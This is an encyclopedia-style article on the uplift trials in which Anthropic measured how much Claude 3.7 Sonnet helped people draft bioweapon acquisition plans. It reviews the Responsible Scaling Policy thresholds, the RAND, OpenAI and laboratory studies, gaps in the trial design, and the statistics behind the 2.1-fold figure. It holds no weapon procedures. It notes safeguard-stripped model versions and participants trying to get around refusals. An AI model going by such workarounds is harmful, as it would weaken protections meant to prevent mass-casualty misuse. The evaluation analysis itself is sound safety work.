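# The bioweapons-planning uplift trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

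## Why Anthropic tested Claude's help with bioweapons planning

The bioweapons-planning uplift trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were two controlled experiments that Anthropic, an American AI company, reported in February 2025. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest language model at the time, with its safeguards removed. Those with the model scored about twice as high on average. But Anthropic reported that every plan contained mistakes that would make it fail in the real world, and it released the model under the same level of safeguards as its earlier models.

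Anthropic described the trials in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a document released with the model that reports its tests and safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a "hybrid reasoning" model, which means that users can get a quick answer or switch on "extended thinking" to have the model write out its reasoning at length first. Extended thinking helps most with problems that have many steps, and Anthropic used it throughout its weapons-related tests.

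### The policy behind the trials

Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The policy commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The version in force when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024.

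The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level includes deployment safeguards, which are meant to prevent people from misusing a model, and security safeguards, which are meant to prevent them from stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). ASL-2, which applied to every Anthropic model at the time, includes training the model to be harmless, enforcing a usage policy, detecting misuse automatically, and keeping security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. Under the stricter ASL-3, deployment safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security has to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* lists real-time monitoring and tighter internal access controls among the ASL-3 measures Anthropic was considering.

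A model must move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that Anthropic specifies in advance. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. It reasons that such help could greatly increase the number of people able to do damage with these weapons, and that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much.

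Anthropic has to show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and if it can't, it must act as though the model had reached it. Showing that a model is below a threshold is called a "rule-out", and showing that it has reached one is called a "rule-in". Anthropic must run full tests when a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure combining raw computation with better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and related techniques. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, can also order full testing.

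Anthropic has changed the policy several times since. It added a second CBRN threshold in March 2025, covering help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Only the original CBRN threshold applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Why biology, and why whole plans

Before Anthropic can rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has to set out the most likely and most consequential routes to harm: who the attackers are, how they would proceed, and where they would get stuck without a model. For CBRN weapons, it focused on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics.

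Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains the company's reasons more fully ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of system Claude is). The effects of an attack with a virus can spread far beyond the original target, whereas those of most other weapons stay local. Laboratory supplies have also become cheaper and more standardised, so the difficulty of getting materials protects people less than it used to. Know-how therefore makes up more of the remaining barrier, and a language model might supply it.

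Anthropic also focused its own testing on biological weapons partly because government bodies helped assess the other types. It did not test this model for chemical weapons risks itself, relying instead on analysis by the US and UK governments' AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level findings because the underlying information is sensitive.

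Anthropic mostly studied whether a model can help someone complete a long series of advanced tasks, rather than whether it can answer single dangerous questions correctly. The processes that worry Anthropic require both knowledge and skill, go wrong easily, and often contain one or more bottlenecks. If a project has ten necessary, independent steps and someone has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, the whole project succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. If the chance for each step rises to 99 percent, the project succeeds about 90 percent of the time. A model that answers nine out of ten questions correctly may therefore be of limited use for the whole project, and a fairly small improvement in its reliability could matter a lot.

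Anthropic also chose to measure success relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. It gives no reason in the system card. The most plausible reason is that a fixed baseline keeps risk from growing unnoticed. If each new model helped people 20 percent more than the last, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never measure more than a 20 percent gain, even though the total would have doubled after four models. But nobody in 2025 could still use the internet as it was in 2023. Search engines had begun to put AI-written answers above their results, and a participant who reads those already has some of the help that the comparison is supposed to exclude.

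### What uplift means

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. For example, suppose forty people who have never kept bees each write a plan for getting a hive through its first winter. Twenty of them, the control group, can use only the internet, while the other twenty, the model-assisted group, can also use a chatbot. An experienced beekeeper who doesn't know who had the chatbot marks every plan out of 100. If the control group averages 40 and the model-assisted group 60, the chatbot has added 20 points, and the uplift ratio (the model-assisted average divided by the control average) is 1.5.

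The plans may all still be bad. Someone can score 60 by getting the feeding and insulation right, but lose the colony because they forgot about parasites. A mistake that would make the plan fail in practice, however good the rest of it is, is called a critical failure. An experiment like this one, which compares people who have a model with people who don't, is called an uplift trial.

Now suppose the beekeeper gives the chatbot an exam instead, and it scores 95 percent. The score measures only the chatbot's performance, so the uplift is still unknown. Its answers might all be on the first beekeeping website a novice would find, in which case the uplift could be nil. Novices might also ask it the wrong questions or fail to notice its mistakes. The exam can't measure uplift because it doesn't involve a human user or a comparison with the internet.

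Anthropic reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that within a year its models had gone from below to comfortably above the expert baseline on a test of virology troubleshooting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also beat human experts on one kind of question about laboratory work but was still worse than them at reading scientific figures. To find out what this strong but uneven knowledge meant for actual risk, Anthropic ran small controlled studies with people. By then, some of the written tests were also no longer informative. Anthropic considered one public set of biology questions saturated, meaning that models scored too high on it for the result to rule anything out.

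OpenAI's researchers had argued for using human participants a year earlier, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). They pointed out that a model often gives better information when a person can adjust the question, correct mistakes and follow up. An automated test with a fixed list of questions can't capture this. It also doesn't account for people who ignore the model, as a small fraction of those with access did in OpenAI's experiment. The researchers found more dangerous material online than they had expected, so a model that merely repeats such material would look alarming in a knowledge test but add little to what people could already find.

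### The two studies of January 2024

Anthropic's trials had two well-known predecessors, published within a week of each other. RAND, an American policy research organisation, announced the earlier one on 25 January 2024 in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is the full report.

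Mouton and colleagues put researchers into teams of three that played malicious groups planning an attack. The main comparison had twelve teams across four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and for operational feasibility.

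The "viability" score is the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product), so a plan with uneven ratings scores lower than it would with an ordinary average. One team got 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gives a viability of 2.37 instead of 2.88.

The chatbots made no detectable difference. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. If the chatbots had no real effect, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.64. Researchers usually want this probability, called the p-value, to be below 0.05. None of the twelve plans scored 7 or higher, the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

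The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8. This makes a large benefit from those two chatbots unlikely, but with only twelve teams, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Refusals seem to have been a further problem, judging by the chat logs. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but some of its users lost time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues were thus testing chatbots with their safeguards on, which makes sense for finding out what an ordinary user could get out of them in 2023, but is much less useful for finding out what information the models contained. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability needs a helpful-only model, a version with its harmlessness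 safeguards removed, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

Three additional teams all had a chatbot, but their results varied widely depending on who took part. Two teams with little experience of either biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst plans of all fifteen. A team of people highly skilled with language models produced the best, at 5.24, though fewer experts graded it and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues credit that team's result mainly to diligent reading of published research and hardly at all to the chatbot. They concluded that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, which is a problem for anyone planning a small trial.

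OpenAI published a larger study on 31 January 2024, which tested individuals. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Anyone in the internet-only group who used an AI tool, including those built into search engines, would be disqualified. Everyone completed five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

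With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 and 0.41. Participants with the model worked no faster. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it noted that total accuracy, tested alone and without the correction, would have been significant. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. It also questioned the usual standard of proof, which guards mainly against false alarms, because missing a real danger may do far more harm in a test for dangerous abilities.

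The larger gain among experts may be due to their expertise or to the version of GPT-4 they used. Their version answered risky questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

Two months later Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either study as conclusive, given their limitations. Brent and McKelvey (2025) were much more worried in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people mostly learn by doing. Anthropic described the RAND experiment as similar in design to its own trials and attributed the clearer warning signs in its later results to better models. Better models probably explain a large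 part of the difference, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards.

Neither study quite tested the case that Anthropic's threshold describes, which is help for people with basic technical training. Ruling out that a model crosses the threshold requires knowing what it can do for them when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave its unrestricted model only to the experts. RAND's inexperienced teams used chatbots that still had their safeguards, and RAND had no equally inexperienced team without a chatbot to compare them with.

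## How the trials were run and what the design can show

Anthropic's trials came closer to that case, because the people with a model had a version of Claude that didn't refuse. Some participants were Anthropic employees, and others came through a contractor called Sepal. Each of these two pools had a control group with only basic internet resources and a group that also had this version of Claude. Everyone had 12 hours over two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. That is more than twice as long as OpenAI's participants had, but far less than the 80 hours RAND allowed.

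Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no guidance on which tools to use or how to use them. The consulting firm Deloitte then graded the plans with a detailed rubric, and Anthropic reported the results as percentages. In the caption of the results chart, Anthropic also compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Some people presumably planned with the older model too, though Anthropic doesn't describe this in the text.

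The lack of coaching is realistic in one way, since a would-be attacker has no instructor, but an attacker could practise with a chatbot for months. In a 12-hour trial, people who never learn to use the model well lower their group's average, which makes the model look less helpful than it could be. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for how AI companies should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift trials. Many had seen model-assisted groups use AI less than expected. Most thought participants in a test of a model's maximum ability should have some training with AI tools or already know them well.

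Anthropic's employees probably knew Claude well, which is a good reason to include them. But they may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and colleagues can share information with each other. Using a second pool of outsiders partly offsets these problems.

### Which version of Claude people used

Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet: an early one with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only ones, two release candidates and the final model. The uplift trials used one or more snapshots from before the final model, most likely one or both of the helpful-only ones. Anthropic mentions "various model snapshots" in one passage and a single earlier snapshot in another, so it's unclear whether both pools used the same one.

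Anthropic did not repeat the trials with the final model. It ran its automated tests on that model and checked that the scores fell within the distribution it had seen for the snapshot used in the trials. This is decent evidence that the final model didn't have much more knowledge of biology, but weaker evidence about uplift, which automated tests can't measure directly. For example, if the last stage of training made Claude better at detecting when a user has misunderstood something, its answers to a fixed list of questions might stay the same even though a novice would get more help from it.

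A big change of this kind between two snapshots of one model seems unlikely. But Anthropic found that the snapshots had different strengths, with some doing better on CBRN tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. In the internal report that informed the release decision, Anthropic used the highest score any snapshot reached. That protects against relying on a weak snapshot in the automated tests, but not in a trial run on only some of the snapshots.

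### What Anthropic left out

McCaslin and colleagues published their standard in August 2025, six months after the system card, so Anthropic couldn't have followed it. Its 28 formal criteria cover only benchmarks, which are tests that a model takes by itself. An appendix gives provisional advice for human uplift studies and refers researchers to the reporting rules of clinical medicine for much of the rest. The advice is still a useful list of what an outside reader would want to know. The last row of the table comes from the standard's template for benchmarks that people grade, but applies just as well here.

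| McCaslin and colleagues ask for | Text of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card |
|---|---|
| Why the researchers chose the task, and whether experts advised on it | The task in general terms |
| How they recruited participants, with education and biology experience | Employees, and people from Sepal |
| What a sample of that size can and can't show | No group sizes |
| Steps to stop participants breaking the rules | None described |
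| Participants' experience and training with AI | No coaching; experience not stated |
| Which model, safeguards and tools participants had | An unnamed snapshot, safeguards removed, any software |
| Number of graders, their agreement, and whether they knew who had the model | Deloitte, with a detailed rubric |

The missing group sizes matter most, because without them nobody can work out how large a difference luck alone might produce. Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people in the later version of the trial, which tested its Claude 4 models. If the groups in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials were about that small, each participant had a lot of influence on the group's average. In a group of eight, someone who scores 40 points above the others' average raises the group's average by 5 points. RAND's small trial had the same problem.

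Anthropic calls the experiments "controlled trials", which means they had a control group but not necessarily that participants were assigned at random. If the people given Claude knew more biology or were more enthusiastic about AI, part of the measured uplift would be due to those differences. Random assignment would make such an imbalance less likely, but it could still easily happen in groups of eight or ten.

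It's also unclear whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from people who had access to Claude. A grader who expects those plans to be better may mark them more generously. Removing the names might not prevent this, since text that a chatbot helped write is often recognisable. Deloitte's experts spent three days questioning Claude in a separate test of the same model, and if any of them also graded plans, they would have known its style.

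Anthropic refers to "novices" in its summary of one of its uplift studies but doesn't define the word. Participants with more than the basic technical training that the capability threshold describes would write better plans without help, which leaves less room for uplift, but they might also be better at catching Claude's mistakes. It is therefore unclear whether using such participants would overstate or understate the uplift, or by how much.

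The uplift ratio also depends on how many points in the rubric are easy enough for everyone to earn. If the control group averages 20 points and the model-assisted group averages 40, the ratio is 2. Adding ten points that everyone earns raises the averages to 30 and 50 and lowers the ratio to about 1.7, although the model helped exactly as much as before. Something similar may have happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2025, Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53 under an updated rubric from Deloitte, compared with about 2.1 originally. It didn't say what had changed in the rubric or whether Deloitte had regraded the same plans.

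Anthropic doesn't describe how it kept the control group from using AI. Participants in that group could have seen AI-written search results, and because the trial ran over two days, they could also have asked a chatbot for advice in between. McCaslin and colleagues warn about both problems and suggest giving participants devices with monitoring software.

These gaps could bias the result in either direction. Graders who favour plans written with Claude would make the uplift look larger than it is. A control group that secretly used AI, or participants who didn't know how to use the model, would make it look smaller. Underestimating the uplift is the more dangerous error when a company wants to show that a model is safe to release, because it could make an unsafe model look safe.

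### How much secrecy the subject requires

Anthropic considers some of its CBRN thresholds and results too sensitive to publish. It says it shares the complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models. McCaslin and colleagues accept that companies have to withhold some details. They recommend that companies give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report.

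Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, complained about the lack of detail in June 2025. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. They used the Claude 4 version of Anthropic's trial as their example, but the complaint also applies to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet version. Anthropic hadn't published the rubric or the range of possible scores, which made its risk thresholds hard to interpret. They concluded that outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for the results, even with the companies that disclosed the most. They saw this as an incentive problem, since a company that finds a dangerous ability has to accept extra safety measures and delays.

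They allowed that secrecy is partly justified. A published rubric for bioweapons plans could tell an attacker what a good plan contains. But they thought this couldn't explain every omission, because companies also leave out details that would be of no use to an attacker. This seems right. Knowing how many people were in each group, or whether the graders knew who had Claude, wouldn't help an attacker. Anthropic later published the group sizes for the Claude 4 trial.

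A reader in mid-2025 could make this complaint about the design of Anthropic's trial only because Anthropic had run one and described it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies on safety, compared seven firms and found such a trial at Anthropic but not at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The Anthropic trial it listed was again the Claude 4 version. Its entries for the other firms presumably refer to their newer models, because OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study in January 2024 and Ho and Berg mention an uplift trial for Meta's Llama 3.

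### What a written plan can stand in for

Even a flawless trial of this kind would measure only how well people write plans. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found tasks on paper "highly dubious" as a substitute for actually doing the work. One advantage of such tasks is that participants can choose any route and plan the whole project, while a laboratory study can usually afford to equip people for only a few steps.

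The main objection is that much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, especially physical skill. A person can write down the correct procedure and still fail at it repeatedly. Ho and Berg agree that text-based trials don't capture this, but they suspect that sceptics exaggerate its importance. They report that expert virologists don't seem to treat physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles. They also point out that some tacit knowledge isn't physical. For instance, an experienced scientist may know from practice what usually goes wrong with a procedure, and a model could pass this on in words.

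Sceptics also argue that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's planning task might partly cover how to get access to one, though they couldn't tell without more details, and planning to get access is different from having it. They reply to the sceptics that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities, and that such facilities may not be necessary. They conclude that both objections are reasonable but not strong enough to rule out the risk.

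Anthropic similarly concedes that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios, which also depend on tacit knowledge, access to materials and equipment, and the attacker's persistence. It says it is unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge, and how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. It relies on a probabilistic model to make that translation, but doesn't describe the model.

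A good plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out. Anthropic relies on the critical failures in participants' plans, which are better evidence that the participants couldn't carry them out. But a participant submits a plan once and gets no feedback, whereas someone in a laboratory can see that a step has failed and ask the model why. Some mistakes that ruin a plan on paper might therefore only delay a patient person in practice.

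### Evidence from the laboratory

The obvious way to find out is to put people in a real laboratory. Anthropic had tried this on a very small scale in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so Claude had little room to improve the results. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had thought, though a trial with so few people and such easy tasks can provide only weak evidence.

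In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. This is almost certainly the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They list the forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation among their funders, and thank Anthropic staff for help with the design and operations. The study described in the forum's *Latest from the FMF* also matches, with novices working at the same level of laboratory safety, a comparison with the internet alone, and an advisory board to review the results before publication. The one difference is that the forum described using a single leading AI model, while Hong and colleagues provided several. The funders advised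 on the design but had no authority over it.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. The control group could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked, including the AI answers in search engines. The model-assisted group had the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers (separate filters that detect harmful content) were switched off, though Hong and colleagues don't describe the models as helpful-only. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, so the training couldn't favour one group.

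The participants then worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks with harmless materials. They had goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, about 19 percent in the control group and 40 percent in the model-assisted group. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 experienced forecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology, whose predictions came to 12 and 27 percent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

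There were some signs that the models helped. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also passed the earlier ones.

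The models' test scores had suggested a bigger effect. One of the trial's co-authors notes in a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded a photo of their work to one. People who used the models more weren't detectably more successful on the one task where enough participants succeeded for the researchers to check.

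Hong and colleagues' result is compatible with Anthropic's planning result. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their participants didn't need help getting them, and a model may be more useful for that than for manual work. The two experiments also measured different things. Anthropic compared average marks for plans, which can double without any plan becoming good enough to work. If it had counted only the plans without critical failures, both groups would have scored zero, leaving no ratio to report.

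The laboratory trial also does not confirm that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave real uplift. The interval around its estimate of 1.4 includes Anthropic's reported 2.1, but it also includes 1, which would mean no help. Participants had newer models than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could switch between them or use several at once.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Eight months earlier, Ho and Berg had explained why studies like this can mislead in either direction. They may overstate uplift if they provide a laboratory that a real attacker would have to build, and understate it if they give people a few weeks for work that a determined attacker would continue for much longer.

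## The scores and the 2.1-fold uplift figure

The average score doubled with Claude in both pools of participants, the people from Sepal and Anthropic's employees. Anthropic published an average score with a ± figure for each of the four groups. The last two columns of the table follow from the averages.

| Participants | Control group | Model-assisted group | Uplift ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
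| Sepal | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 50 / 24 = 2.08 | 26 points |
| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 57 / 27 = 2.11 | 30 points |

Anthropic reported a "within-group uplift" of about 2.1, comparing Sepal participants only with other Sepal participants and employees only with other employees. The employees scored somewhat higher with or without Claude. Dividing the employees' score with Claude by the Sepal participants' score without it would give 2.4, but part of that would be due to differences between the two groups.

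### What the ratio and the difference leave out

A ratio of 2.1 could describe an improvement from 4 to 8.4 percent or from 45 to 95 percent, and only the second would be worrying. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in a low control score. If the Sepal control group had averaged 28 percent instead of 24, the ratio would have been 1.8, even with no change in the plans people wrote with Claude.

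If nobody can score more than 100 percent, the uplift ratio can't exceed 4.2 for the Sepal pool or 3.7 for the employees, however good the model is. Ho and Berg noticed this problem in the Claude 4 version of the trial, where the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant extra risk would have required an average score of 125 percent.

The difference in points avoids these problems, but it treats all points alike. Thirty extra points could come from adding detail to steps people already had roughly right, or from solving the one step that had stopped everybody, which would be far more useful to an attacker.

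Without Claude, the Sepal participants missed an average of 76 points out of 100 and the employees missed 73. Those with access to Claude missed about a third fewer points in the Sepal group and two fifths fewer among the employees. Anthropic took scores below 50 percent as a sign that several key steps were wrong, and the Sepal participants with Claude averaged right at 50 percent.

### How precise the figure is

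Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± figures mean. They could be standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary within a group. They could also be standard errors, which estimate how much a group's average would vary if Anthropic repeated the trial with new people, or 95 percent confidence intervals, which extend about two standard errors on either side of the average. A later study of novices using language models, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, specifies a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for its finding that participants were 4.16 times as accurate with a model.

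Anthropic published no such interval for the 2.1-fold figure, so a reader can only estimate one by assuming a group size. Nine people per group would be in line with the later trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models. The ranges below are therefore illustrations, not Anthropic's results.

If ± is a standard deviation, the standard error for each group of nine people is that figure divided by three (the square root of nine), or 3 points for the Sepal control group and 7 points for the Sepal participants with Claude. These are 12.5 and 14 percent of the two averages. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the ratio is about 19 percent. A 95 percent range covers 1.96 standard errors in each direction. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios because their errors multiply, that means dividing and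 multiplying 2.08 by about 1.44, which gives a range of 1.4 to 3.0. A cruder method that adds and subtracts the same amount gives 1.3 to 2.9.

| Meaning of ± | Sepal | Anthropic employees | Both pools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.4 to 3.0 | 1.5 to 2.9 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| 95 percent interval around the average | 1.2 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 1.4 to 3.0 |

If the margins were standard errors, the ranges would be even wider, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the scores. In a group of nine, a standard error of 21 points implies a standard deviation of 63, and nine scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above about 53. The margins seem most likely to be standard deviations.

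The one high individual score that Anthropic reports, 91 percent, weakly supports the same conclusion. If ± were a 95 percent interval, the employees' scores with Claude would have a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, and the best of nine people would typically score at or above 100 percent. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of nine would typically score about 87 percent.

All the ranges in the table exclude 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why people with Claude did better. But all except one extend past 2.8, the highest uplift at which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. The ratios for the two pools differ by only 0.03, but this close match is mostly chance and so less reassuring than it looks. With groups of nine, two trials of the same model would typically produce ratios about 0.4 apart.

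These ranges account only for chance differences in who took part. They leave out grading error, which could be just as large, since Deloitte's updated rubric later reduced the ratio to 1.53. The same grader scored both pools, so combining them doesn't average out the grader's mistakes.

### The spread and the score of 91 percent

Scores varied more than twice as much among people with Claude as among people without it. Some participants may have used the model much better than others. Claude could also have raised everyone's score by the same factor, since the averages doubled too and the spread stayed at roughly 35 to 40 percent of the average in all four groups. Multiplying every score by 2.1 would have turned a spread of 9 points into 19, which is close to what happened. Nobody wrote plans both with and without the model, so there is no way to tell from the scores which explanation is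 right.

The pattern also didn't recur in the Claude 4 trial. Anthropic reported 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

A wide spread matters because an average can understate the risk. Suppose ten people using one model all score 50, while nine people using another model score 45 and a tenth scores 95. Both groups average 50, but if a plan needs 90 points to be workable, only the second group has produced a workable plan. One capable attacker may be enough for a catastrophe, so the second model is more dangerous.

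The published figures allow a rough version of this calculation. If the ± values are standard deviations and scores follow a bell curve, about 8 percent of people like the Sepal participants and 12 percent of people like the employees would score above 80 with Claude, and almost nobody would without it. The groups were too small to estimate the extremes of a distribution well, so these percentages could be far off, but when the average score doubles, the number of very high scores can clearly increase by much more.

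One Anthropic employee with Claude did score 91 percent. Yet according to Anthropic, even the highest-scoring plan contained critical failures.

A plan's critical failures are more reassuring if there are many of them and they would be hard to fix, but Anthropic gave no count for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the Claude 4 trial, it charted critical failures separately from the scores, and it later wrote that people with those models made substantially fewer of them than the control group. A plan that scored 91 percent could contain one mistake that a second reader would catch or five that only a specialist would notice, and the first case would be much more worrying.

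A Hacker News user called lebovic wrote in 2026 that they had taken part in Anthropic's internal trial and that one non-expert got "huge uplift" from the model. lebovic cited page 25 of an Anthropic document, and the score of 91 percent appears on page 25 of the system card, so they probably meant the participant who got that score. If so, lebovic adds that this participant was not an expert, which Anthropic doesn't mention. But the comment is an unverified recollection from more than a year after the trials, and lebovic doesn't explain how they knew about another participant's background or results.

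A trial like this can't measure uplift for a single person, because that would require knowing what the same person would have written without Claude. This participant's score is 64 points above the employees' control average, or about seven times the control group's ± figure, so the model probably contributed something. But the participant may have known more biology than anyone in the control group, or been unusually good at finding and reading research, like the members of RAND's best team. The participant's background and chat logs would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Anthropic published neither.

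The overall result doesn't depend on this one person. Leaving them out of the group of nine would lower the employees' average with Claude from 57 to about 53 percent and the uplift ratio from 2.11 to 1.95.

Lebovic regards tests like these as a lower bound on what people can get out of a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, worries in his review of the release, *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025), that participants had too little scaffolding (tools and software built around the model) compared with what they would soon be able to get. Both points concern how much help a model could give in the future or to skilled users, so they don't show that the measured 2.1 was too low for the participants and tools in the trial.

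### Comparison with the previous model

Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed comparably to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which had been available since October 2024. The 2.1-fold figure measures the gap between Claude and the internet, not what the new release added, and most of that gap seems to have existed already. Anyone who could get past the older model's safeguards could probably have had similar help four months earlier.

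Other tests also suggest a small advance. Anthropic reports that both models beat human experts on 18 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Mowshowitz saw little progress on several of the other biology tests. However, Deloitte's experts found that the new model was sometimes better at giving accurate and relevant information, although it still made critical errors.

The finding of "comparable" scores is imprecise because the groups were so small. If each model had nine users and their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages could differ by up to about 18 points through luck alone, so a real improvement of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

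The comparison is still somewhat surprising, because only the newer model had extended thinking. Perhaps the participants' skill and time limited their plans more than the model's reasoning did. The plans may also have depended mainly on knowledge, which extended thinking doesn't supply.

A larger jump came three months later. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, the uplift ratio was 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4's figure may be too low, since Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Uplift still appears to have barely changed between one pair of releases and risen sharply between the next, so it is risky to predict a new model's uplift from the last one's.

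## How Anthropic went from the scores to its release decision

Anthropic compared the trial results with limits for the model-assisted group's average score and for the uplift ratio. An average of 80 percent would indicate that the model had reached the ASL-3 capability threshold, while scores below 50 percent would suggest that several key steps were wrong. An uplift ratio of 5 or more in a real-world trial would mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

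The model-assisted Sepal group averaged 50 percent, which was at the lower limit for the average score, and the other model-assisted group averaged 57 percent, which was between the two limits. The uplift ratio of about 2.1 was below both limits for the ratio. When Anthropic summarized the trials' result, it compared only the ratio with its limit.

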